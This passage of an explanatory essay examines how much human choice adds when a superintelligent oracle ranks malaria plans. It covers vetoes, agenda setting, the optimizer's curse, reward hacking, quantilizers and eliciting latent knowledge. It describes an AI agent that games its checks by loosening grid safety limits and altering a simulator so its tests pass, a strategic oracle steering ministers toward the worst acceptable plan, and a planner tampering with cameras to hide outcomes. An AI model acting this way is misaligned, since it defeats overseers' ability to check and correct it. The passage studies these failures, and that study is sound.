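`system: log2(2^40 / 8) = 37 bits`

`person: log2(8 / 1) = 3 bits`

The minister does 7.5% of the narrowing, or slightly more if "none of these" counts as a ninth option. This is an upper limit, because a choice supplies less information when it can be predicted from the ranking. If ministers take the top plan nine times in ten and spread their other choices evenly over the remaining seven, they supply only 0.75 bits on average, instead of 3.

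Comparing more options adds to the ministry's share of the narrowing very slowly, because each extra bit requires twice as many plans. To do half the narrowing, the ministry would have to compare about a million plans. Changing the request is a much faster way to contribute. If 999 of every 1,000 candidates were variants of the gene drive, a minister could supply about 10 bits in one sentence by ruling out gene drives.

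The 7.5% figure means little by itself because it depends on the number of candidates counted. The minister's share is 15% with a million candidates and 3% with the 4^50 possible district plans, although the minister does the same thing in both cases.

A bigger problem is that bits measure the amount of selection, not its importance. Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order in which someone prefers the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. Choosing between blue nets and green nets takes one bit, and so does deciding whether to release an organism that nobody could remove afterward. A reviewer who stops one plan in a hundred supplies about 0.08 bits per plan on average. If that one plan would have been a catastrophe, the veto matters more than the rest of the selection.

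### Having the last word with little influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use a related measure to work out how much a person contributes when a machine gives advice. Their example is a weapon system. The machine classifies each object as a target or not, and a human operator, who has some separate information, decides whether to fire. The operator's share of the outcome is

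`H(Z|Y) / H(Z)`

where Z is the final action, Y is the machine's classification, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A share of 0 means that anyone who knows the machine's classification knows what will happen. A share of 1 means that the classification is no help in predicting it.

The operator can overrule the machine every time, but the operator's share of the decision drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. It is close to zero once the machine is more than three times as good. The model assumes a perfectly rational operator, so laziness doesn't explain the drop. When the machine is that much better, the rational choice is nearly always to agree with it.

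The human's share rises again if the person and the machine's designers want different things. Even with a machine three times as good, the share rises to 40–50% when the operator's threshold for firing is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. That threshold depends partly on how bad the operator thinks each kind of mistake would be. If the ministry's case is similar, the minister will add almost nothing to a superintelligent forecast of how well nets work, but could add a lot by giving the neighbours more weight than they have in the ranking score.

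A large share shows that people affect the result, but not that they improve it. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%.

### What a veto is worth

The value of a veto depends on how well the reviewer can tell bad plans from good ones. Suppose a share p of the plans that reach the ministry are harmful, and a reviewer catches a share d of those without rejecting any good ones. If the minister then picks at random from what is left, the chance of picking a harmful plan is

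`p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)`

If 50 of 1,000 plans are harmful (p = 0.05) and the reviewer catches 60% of those (d = 0.6), 20 harmful plans remain among 970, or about 2.1%. If the reviewer catches none (d = 0), the chance that a plan is harmful stays at 5%, even if the ministry's procedures require someone to sign the form. Reducing it to 1% requires catching 81% of harmful plans, and reducing it to 0.1% requires catching 98%. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking, would lower d.

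False alarms also matter. A reviewer who rejects 60% of good and bad plans alike doesn't reduce the share of harmful plans, which is still 5% among those that remain.

The formula treats all harms as equal, so it doesn't show when a veto is worthwhile. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a way to include the stakes. In its model, a robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a human decides whether to stop it. If the human stops exactly those plans that would do more harm than good, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever the plan could turn out to be either good or harmful overall. As with gathering any information before acting, waiting helps because the human's decision reveals whether the plan is good. A tool has no off switch to protect, but people can use the same calculation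 to decide whether a choice step is worth having.

Say that a plan has a 95% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, and that rejecting it scores zero. The expected results are:

| Review | Expected result |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| Catches every harmful plan, rejects no good ones | 95 |
| Catches 60% of harmful plans, rejects no good ones | 75 |
| Catches 60% of harmful plans, rejects 40% of good ones | 37 |

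So a mediocre reviewer can add a lot when the possible harm is large, but one who rejects more than about a third of the good plans leaves the ministry worse off than having no review. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

The human in their model knows how good the plan is, which is a lot to assume of a minister reading a superintelligence's forecasts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and lets each side see only part of the situation. It proves that an AI can always defer to a fully informed, rational human, and never needs to defer when it is fully informed itself. Between these extremes, giving the human more information doesn't always give the AI more reason to defer. To be fully informed, the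 oracle would have to know what the ministry values, and the minister is most likely to know something about those values that the system doesn't.

### Eight plans with the same flaw

A list of eight plans looks safer than a single proposal. If each plan had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, the chance that all eight were harmful would be 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion, and a good reviewer would almost certainly find a safe one.

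But the eight plans come from the same generator, predictor and scoring rule. Suppose the ministry's records miss most of the malaria cases in one border region. Every plan will send too little there, and the disease will keep returning from that region whichever plan the minister picks. If there is a 5% chance of such a flaw, there is a 5% chance that all eight plans have it. The minister either notices the problem and rejects the whole list, or misses it in all eight plans. The veto formula still applies, but to the whole list, so the ministry is no safer than if it had been given one plan to accept or reject.

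Grouping similar plans won't fix this, because the forecasts for plans as different as nets and injections can depend on the same bad case counts. The ministry would do better to have someone check those counts without using the oracle.

### Who sets the agenda

A veto also gives people much less control when somebody else chooses what they vote on. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this for public spending. Only one official, the "setter", can propose a budget, and the setter wants the largest one that voters will approve. The setter makes them a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the setter can't change.

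Suppose we compare the malaria plans only by how much they would add to yearly spending, in hundreds of millions of dollars. The present programme is at 0 and the ministry's ideal is 4. If the ministry judges plans by their distance from 4, it will accept anything between 0 and 8. A setter who wants to spend more can therefore propose 7.9, and the ministry will accept because 7.9 is 3.9 away from its ideal and 0 is 4 away. The ministry has chosen freely and correctly, but it is barely better off than under the present programme.

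A bad fallback gives the setter more power. If spending would otherwise fall by $200 million, to −2, the ministry will accept almost 10. If it would otherwise rise to 3, the setter can get only 5. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to pay for a new one, even though the best size for the new bridge may be the same whatever the old one's condition. The ministry's fallback is bad because people will keep dying of malaria if it rejects every plan.

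The setter may be sincere, like the school superintendents Romer and Rosenthal mention, who believe that the community needs what they provide. An oracle could produce the same result without any beliefs or aims. If its score counts only the chance of ending transmission, and spending more always raises that chance slightly, the most expensive plans will rank highest, and the real setter will be whoever wrote the scoring rule.

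This is an extreme case, and Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The ministry sees eight plans and can ask for more, both of which should help.

How much the eight plans help depends on how far apart they are. If they run from 7.2 to 7.9, the ministry takes 7.2. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) study what menu a self-interested proposer would offer when unsure exactly what the chooser wants. The risk of a veto can make the proposer generous. Under some conditions, the proposer does best by offering everything between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal, so the chooser often gets exactly what she wants. But if the proposer knows her preferences, the result is the same as in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

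The more a ministry reveals about its values, the better an oracle can rank plans for it. But an oracle with aims of its own, or a developer with an interest in the result, could use the same information to find the worst plan the ministry would still accept.

Asking for other options works well if the search does what people request. The ministry sees 7.9, asks for something at half the cost, and gets roughly 4. Asking is less reliable when the proposer is strategic. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies a proposer who can keep making offers to a chooser who can keep refusing. When both are patient, the proposer may back down until the chooser gets nearly her ideal outcome, or may give up almost nothing by using a tactic called leapfrogging.

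Suppose the proposer wants 10, and the ministry's ideal is either 4 or 7. The proposer first offers slightly less than 4. A ministry whose ideal is 4 accepts. A ministry whose ideal is 7 refuses, because it expects an offer of 10 next, which is slightly closer to 7 than the first offer. The proposer learns from the refusal that the ideal is 7. It can then insist on 10, and the ministry will accept because 10 is still better than 0. This tactic is better for the proposer if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the ideal is 7. Otherwise it is better to offer 8 at once, which both kinds of ministry would accept.

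A ministry that must decide before the next rainy season can't refuse many offers, so it is closer to the original take-it-or-leave-it case. A parliament may do even worse than a minister. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under fairly general conditions, an agenda setter who can keep making proposals to a group of voters gets their own favourite outcome.

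People could regain control of the agenda by writing the options themselves, as they would for a "low-bandwidth" oracle that only picks from a list of answers they have prepared. But choosers often know what they want and lack the time or expertise to find candidates, as Kartik and colleagues point out. The ministry wanted an oracle for this reason.

### What the choice step can add

The minister's choice can still add a good deal, but each contribution depends on something else:

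- People can bring knowledge of their own values. A minister may know that villagers would refuse yearly injections, or that a neighbouring government would treat stray mosquitoes as an attack. This only helps if the plans differ in those respects and the display shows it.
- They can veto a plan. For this to help, they have to recognise harmful plans reasonably well, and the country has to be able to live with the fallback.
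- They can wait. Two years of field trials are useful only if the results could change the decision. If the nationwide package would prevent 3,000 deaths a year, delaying it for two years costs about 6,000 lives, so the trials would have to save more than that by improving the plan or preventing a disaster.
- They can be accountable. Voters can remove a minister who chooses badly, which gives the minister a reason to choose carefully. It is unfair to blame a minister who had no real power to refuse, or no way of knowing that refusal was necessary. Douer and Meyer describe people in that position as "moral crumple zones", who take the blame when a system fails even though they could do little about it.

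### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control before anyone had a detailed account of it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes one. Roughly, people have this control if the result depends on their own reasons and someone understands the system well enough to answer for it. Having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person might control one part of the process while more important parts are out of reach, or might have so little information that they just press a button when a light comes on.

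The account builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop the process from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can make the process someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that include machines, and propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

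Tracking requires the whole decision-making system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. This is a better way to think about the oracle's 37 bits, which needn't reduce the ministry's control as long as the search would have gone differently if the ministry's reasons had been different.

The ministry can test this by changing a reason and running the cycle again. The ranking passes the test for cost, because doubling the weight on cost changes the order of the plans. The first list fails it for the neighbours' consent, because the gene drive would have come top whether or not the ministry cared about consent. The minister's new constraint fixes this, but it was added only because somebody noticed the problem.

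It is harder to check whether an oracle tracks the facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. An oracle could make a similar mistake if richer districts, which had less malaria anyway, had also bought more nets. Its forecasts for nets would look accurate until the ministry sent nets to poor districts.

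The account doesn't specify whose reasons the system has to track. They could be the minister's, parliament's or the designers', and choosing between them is itself a moral question. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee a good result. A government that understood the gene drive perfectly and released it against its neighbours' wishes would have full control of the decision and bear full blame for it.

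Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it might have, and also understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail with weapons. The programmers know the machine's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the machine. The ministry could easily fail in the same way. The oracle's developers may know that it had almost no data on gene drives in the wild, and assume that the ministry will allow for this. The minister knows whom the public will blame, but takes the 81% at face value.

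Better training for the minister's staff would help, as would requiring the developers to explain the weak points of each forecast. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that users have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. It is doubtful whether anyone could meet the first duty for a superintelligence. The tracing condition is a little less demanding than it sounds, since it requires an understanding of the system's capabilities and possible effects, not of every step of its reasoning.

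Whoever set up the choice can also be responsible for the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an example in which a captain tells a visitor, Jim, to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. Following the philosopher Frances Kamm, they trace the responsibility to the captain, as the "choice architect" who left Jim with only tragic options. The minister is freer than Jim because she can ask for another list. But if every plan she sees is bad because of a careless scoring rule, the person who wrote the rule shares responsibility for what she picks.

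## Does picking the highest-scored plans also pick the worst errors?

Even a carefully written scoring rule will rate some plans too high and others too low. Sorting then moves the overrated plans towards the top, so the plans on the option list will tend to turn out worse than their scores suggest. This selection error occurs even if no person or part of the machine is trying to mislead the ministry.

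### The optimizer's curse

The standard account is *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), written for decision analysts, who estimate what several alternatives are worth and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if considered alone, the recommended alternative will on average be worth less than its estimate.

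Suppose three alternatives are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so an analyst who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the errors are then less likely to determine which alternative ranks highest. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), which replaced some faulty figures in the original article, puts the average disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart.

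An oracle would compare far more than three plans. Suppose that the plans' true values follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scoring errors follow another, independent of the first. A plan's score is its true value plus its error. For a plan with a given score,

`expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))`

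where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Both variances are 1 here, so on average half of a high score is error. The best of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 on average but is truly worth about 2.3. The same calculation for other searches gives these averages:

| Plans searched | Score of the top-ranked plan | Its true value | True value of the best plan available |
|---|---|---|---|
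| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1 trillion | 10.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |

The overestimate grows from about 1 to about 5, but the true value grows too, so in this model the ministry gains from a longer search and should still pick the top plan. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the decision may be good and the mistake is to believe the number that comes with it. A reader of the post compares this to bidding for a contract, where the lowest bid probably comes from a firm that underestimated its costs.

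The inflated number still matters because the ministry will compare it with things that weren't part of the search. The 12% forecast for the present programme is based on years of records, while the gene drive's 81% is the highest of perhaps a million forecasts. A minister might accept a dispute with neighbouring countries for an 81% chance of ending malaria, but not for a 60% chance.

The choice itself gets worse when some scores are less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulates a ranking of 30 charities whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 50 lives for the 15 well-studied charities and 200 for the 15 speculative ones. The speculative charities are no better on average, but one of them ranked first in 93% of 10,000 runs,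 and it was usually the wrong choice. Funding the highest-scored well-studied charity saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the highest-scored charity overall. The ministry's list has the same weakness, since its top plan has the least evidence behind it.

### When more searching adds nothing

These results depend on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose one plan in 10,000 contains a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds 100 to its score. A search of 1,000 plans will probably include no such blunder. A search of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a plan with that blunder will outscore every sound plan. If there is just one such plan, its expected true value is 0, the same as that of a plan picked at random. So the larger search gives a worse result on average.

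Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential, so a longer search keeps turning up larger errors. They consider all the options that score above some threshold, then raise the threshold without limit. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of those options falls back to the average for all options, because a huge score is nearly always the result of a huge error. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising instead.

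Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, which are programs that learn to score a chatbot's answers. They used the models to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot, and most of the results looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots but weak evidence about forecasts of a ten-year malaria campaign, where one wrong assumption about how mosquitoes spread could make the predicted number of infections wrong by a factor of a hundred. Kwa and colleagues also warn that their proofs about thresholds require errors to be independent of true value, and that real errors probably aren't.

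A maximum score limits how much an error can inflate a plan's ranking score. A chance of success can't exceed 100%, so a mistake in that forecast can add at most 100 points to a plan in the ministry's table. A score in dollars of economic benefit would have no such limit. Even with a maximum, a long enough search could fill the list with plans that wrongly score close to 100.

### Plans that exploit the score

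The errors discussed so far don't depend on what the plans contain, but a flaw in the scoring rule favors certain plans every time. A longer search is more likely to find those plans.

The ministry's test was that nobody should catch malaria locally from year ten onward. Suppose the system forecasts officially recorded cases rather than actual infections. A plan could then pass by ending transmission or, much more cheaply, by closing the rural clinics that report cases. Running the system again with new random errors wouldn't help, because plans that close clinics would rank near the top again.

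*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI agent maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that cause them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The operators could rule out both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks for anyone to rule them all out in advance.

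They support this with a theorem about highly capable systems that maximise a fixed score based only on outcomes. To avoid catastrophe, the score must contain a minimum amount of information about what the designer values. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer would have to list before reaching one that the system can bring about. They suggest this could be millions or billions of terabytes for their coding agent. Random behaviour is safe in their model because causing a catastrophe takes skill.

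The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. That seems too pessimistic for malaria, because a minister who objects to 1,000 deaths will also object to 1,001. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value, and argue that the requirement could remain just as large, because the outcomes in a group may all be out of reach. Their model doesn't include a step where someone chooses a plan, but adding a minister who always takes the top plan wouldn't change the result.

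They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a score with very little information about people's values can do better than an uninformed policy if the system optimises it only weakly.

### What the list could be sorted by

A different ranking score might avoid some of these problems. The patient in Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, who asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, makes a useful test case. Each of the obvious ways to sort the answers could put a terrible one first:

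| Sort by | What the patient might get | What the ministry might get |
|---|---|---|
| The stated goal | Death, which ends the disease at no cost | Forced removal of everyone from malarial districts |
| Predicted approval | A pleasant treatment that doesn't work | A popular plan with a flaw that nobody will notice |
| Approval in hindsight | A dangerous treatment, if only survivors give their opinion | A failed plan with a publicity campaign that persuades people it worked |
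| How accurately the user understands the result | A hopeless prognosis that drives the patient to suicide | A gloomy forecast that makes the ministry give up |

Mistakes in the stated goal are often easy to see. If the forecast shows that the patient dies, the patient will reject the plan and add the missing condition, as the minister did with the gene drive. People can only catch mistakes this way if they understand the forecast.

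Predicted approval covers things that people care about but forgot to mention, which makes it seem safer, but it also makes their own review largely redundant. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 plans are harmful and that the minister would catch 30 of them. A system that predicts her approval correctly will leave out those 30, so any harmful plan on her list will be one of the 20 she would miss, and her review will add no further protection. A larger search will also find more plans that appeal to her only because she can't see what is wrong with them.

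Scoring plans by approval in hindsight solves part of this problem, because a popular plan may lose support when it fails. But by then the plan has had ten years to influence the judges' opinions, and some of the people it harmed may be dead. Sorting by how accurately the user understands the result has a different fault, since it gives high scores to self-fulfilling forecasts.

The stated goal, with a growing list of constraints, seems the least bad of these options for the ministry, because its staff can at least read the rule, argue about it and change it.

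### Experiments with the best of n answers

Researchers can measure selection error by having a language model write n answers to the same question and keeping the one a reward model scores highest. This method, called best-of-n, is a small version of the oracle's search.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the early measurements that later papers build on. Human judgments would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then used the smaller models to pick the best of n. As n increased, the true score rose at first and then fell. It followed the formula

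`true score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)`

Here α and β are constants that depend on the smaller reward model, and a true score of 0 is the average for a single answer. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000. If the true score peaks at about 150 answers and the formula continues to hold, the true score will fall back to 0 at about 24 million answers, and a longer search will do worse than taking the first answer.

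Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a higher score would then always mean a higher expected true value. They think the main cause is that the search reaches answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the reward model might keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra words had stopped helping. Larger reward models and more training data both improved the results.

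*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains the shape of the curve. It proves that for best-of-n and several related methods, as the search gets more intense, the true score either keeps moving in one direction or turns around exactly once. If the score rises and then falls, there is a single best place to stop, called the hacking threshold. The paper also tests a gentler method that picks from the n answers at random but gives high scorers better odds. In one experiment, the reward model was accurate except for its top 5% of answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. With about 50 answers or more, the gentler method improved the true score by about 10% compared with always taking the highest-scored answer.

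To find the threshold with the algorithm, developers need a sample of answers whose true scores they know. For chatbot answers, they can often get those scores from a slower and better judge. But a ministry would have to wait ten years to learn the true score of a single plan.

In the latest experiments on how far to search with a given amount of data, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*) treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They trained much smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and searched up to 8,192 answers to each question. The highest true gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%, even if every comparison is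 relevant to the question.

Their theory also implies that the number of answers searched should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A smaller search wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks exploiting errors in the score. If plans behaved the same way, searching a trillion candidates would require around a trillion comparisons. The analogy is loose, because a forecasting system also learns from evidence about the world, but it is a reason to doubt that a longer search is always better.

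All three sets of experiments measure success with another reward model, so they miss any difference between what that model scores highly and what people want.

### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for plans of its kind, and to move the least reliable estimates furthest. titotal gives their formula as

`corrected estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)`

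`w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)`

where "spread" means standard deviation. Suppose the average malaria plan has a 40% chance of success. For most plans the errors are half as spread out as the true chances, so w is 0.8. For the gene drive they are twice as spread out, so w is 0.2. The gene drive's chance then drops from 81% to 48%, while the nationwide package drops only from 74% to 67%. After subtracting costs, the package comes first with 48 points, seasonal treatment with screened houses is second with 47, and the gene drive is third with 45.

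If all the estimates were equally reliable, the correction would lower the high scores without changing their order. A predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior exactly wouldn't need the correction, since its probabilities would already allow for weak evidence. The Scientist AI aims to match the posterior, but the search would still favor plans that any remaining errors had overrated.

It is hard to find w because nobody can observe the true values or the errors directly. Partly for this reason, Karnofsky's GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse. It does discount some doubtful evidence, and multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13. Errors that several plans share do less to change the order, so a formula that assumes independent errors will correct too much. No correction for noise will remove the plan to close rural clinics, because the system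 can forecast its effect on the official records very reliably.

Showing uncertainty would help the minister see that the 81% is less certain than the 74%. But an ordinary error range doesn't account for the search that produced the plan. In the model with 1,000 plans, a range that contains the true value 95% of the time for a randomly chosen plan contains it only about a third of the time for the highest-scored plan. The display would have to show a range adjusted for that selection.

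Another approach, called pessimism, lowers an option's score when there is reason to distrust it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to best-of-n with a single reward model, because training several is expensive. It also cites earlier evidence that combining several reward models reduces the exploitation of errors but doesn't eliminate it.

The ministry could also ask a separate team to re-estimate the eight listed plans from new data. Errors in the new estimates would not have affected which plans made the list, so these estimates would be free of the original selection error. Choosing the highest of the eight would introduce a little selection error again, but much less than choosing from a million. The method fails if both teams rely on the same faulty records.

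### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how hard the system searches. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), introduced this idea by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. Taylor was concerned about systems that maximise an incomplete goal, such as one that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

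A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those experienced health officials write. It ranks them by score, keeps the top share q, and picks one of those at random. If q is 0.001, it picks from the top one in a thousand, and each of those plans becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was in the original distribution.

Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic. In the worst case, the scoring rule is so bad that every catastrophic plan falls within the top share. The chance of picking one is then

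`0.000001 / 0.001 = 0.001`

The risk is therefore at most one in a thousand, whether the scoring errors are ordinary noise, heavy-tailed blunders or flaws that a plan can exploit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is usually safe even if you can't tell which apple is rotten. According to *when to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on how much more likely any plan can become.

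The cost is a lower-quality plan. In the earlier model, where value and error are equally spread out, the results are:

| Share kept (q) | Average true value | Highest possible risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any ordinary plan) | 0 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 2.8 | 1 in 100 |

If the errors really were normal, the top plan from a trillion would have an average true value of 5.0, more than twice what the quantilizer gets with q at 0.001. Near the bottom of the table, each extra 0.4 or 0.5 of value multiplies the possible risk by ten. Best-of-n has a similar limit on risk when it draws its candidates from the same ordinary distribution. The best of 1,000 such plans can be catastrophic only if at least one of them is, and the chance of that is also at most one in a thousand.

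Offering a list of options weakens the guarantee. If the quantilizer draws eight plans for the ministry, the chance that at least one is catastrophic could be as high as eight in a thousand, and a minister with bad luck or bad judgment might pick that one. Each additional list the minister requests could increase the risk by as much as another eight in a thousand. If 100 ministries each accepted a single plan from a quantilizer, there could be a 10% chance that at least one plan was catastrophic.

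The guarantee also depends on knowing how dangerous ordinary plans are. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its risks. It warns that a smaller q will appear to improve performance while the danger grows, possibly until a sudden failure. A ministry that gets good results with q at 0.01 will be tempted to try 0.001, but its results at 0.01 are poor evidence about a catastrophe it would expect at most once in 10,000 plans.

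The quantilizer also has the same limit as a plan generator that only varies existing programmes. It would almost never offer a gene drive or any of the other unfamiliar plans that people asked a superintelligence to find.

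## Can people judge the outcomes they are shown?

A gentler search and corrected scores can improve the option list, but the minister still has to decide from the simulated outcomes on the display. Somebody has to choose what those simulations include and what they leave out.

### From 60 million numbers to two

A forecast of a ten-year plan has to cover many possible futures, because rainfall, prices and election results are all uncertain. Suppose the predictor simulates 1,000 equally likely futures for each plan and tracks ten quantities in each, such as infections, deaths, spending and drug resistance, across 50 districts for 120 months. That makes 60 million numbers per plan. The ministry's table reduced them to a chance of success and a cost.

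For the nationwide package of vaccination, drug treatment and nets, the chance of success was 74%. The futures behind that figure might look like this:

| Futures | What happens | Malaria deaths over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 740 | Transmission ends by year ten | 14,000 |
| 200 | A few border districts still have cases | 20,000 |
| 60 | The parasite becomes resistant to the drugs, and malaria returns among people who have lost their immunity | 94,000 |

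The average is 20,000 deaths, compared with, say, 50,000 under the present programme, so the package still looks attractive. But in 6% of futures, nearly twice as many people die as under the present programme, and neither the 74% nor the average shows this. A plan that failed only in the mild way could have the same 74%, and the minister would have no reason to prefer it.

The forecast also stops at year ten. A plan that ends transmission on time and loses its funding in year twelve passes the ministry's test, even if malaria is back by year fourteen. And a single probability combines bad luck with ignorance. Part of the 26% chance of failure might come from wet years, which no research can prevent, and part from not knowing how long the vaccine protects people, which a trial could settle. Unless the forecast separates the two, the minister can't tell whether two years of trials would be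 worth the deaths caused by the delay.

Showing her all 60 million numbers wouldn't help. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a drone that streams its camera pictures and laser measurements to a person. The person has all the drone's data but can't make sense of the laser measurements, so the drone can estimate what is in front of it much better than the person can.

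Another approach is to let people explore the simulations. The display in Eli's design explains each plan in very simple terms and gives further explanations on request. It would often have to write textbooks on fields that the AI had invented. Eli imagines whole teams of users spending a very long time in the simulations. It might take teams because a person who views only a few futures could miss the bad ones. Someone who looks at 20 random futures of the nationwide package has a 29% chance of seeing none of the 60 bad ones. If only 1% of futures were bad, the chance of missing them all would be 82%, and it would take about 300 futures to bring that below 5%. At ten minutes per future, viewing 300 futures for each of eight plans would take 400 hours, which a ministry could manage.

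Eli also proposes that the display point out the consequences most likely to upset the user, which could save time. But the same model of human beings would rank the plans and choose the warnings. If that model leaves out something people care about, a terrible plan can rank highly and come with no warning. Eli accepts that even with all this help, a plan could be morally catastrophic in a way nobody recognises, and suggests that people try to pick plans they can reverse.

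### Plans that nobody can follow

The ministry can explore the futures to see what the system predicts, but that doesn't show why anyone should believe the predictions. Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky gave two examples in which no person could grasp the full reason. In one, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and predicts a loss otherwise. The reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, ending in positions that the program rates with a rule of thumb. In the other, an oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people can't confirm for themselves that the protein will fold into the predicted shape.

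The ministry could require each plan to have a short justification, but some good plans may not have one. This requirement would also reward plans for seeming clear, which would reintroduce the problem of choosing messages by their effect on the reader.

Both of Yudkowsky's examples are less worrying than they look, because people can test the result without following the reasoning. A chess player can try different replies to the pawn move and see what the computer does next. A laboratory can make the protein and test it. The ministry can't try an option for ten years and then undo it, so it depends much more on what the system reports.

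### Eliciting latent knowledge

That report may leave out information the system has. Christiano, Cotra and Xu, at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions with good-looking results. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. The prediction model has information about the tampering, but the sensor readings it predicts don't reveal it. The problem, ELK for short, is to get the model to report that information to people.

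An obvious method is to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening. In ARC's main example, the system guards a diamond in a vault, and people ask whether the diamond is still there. They can only train the reporter on situations where they know the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well:

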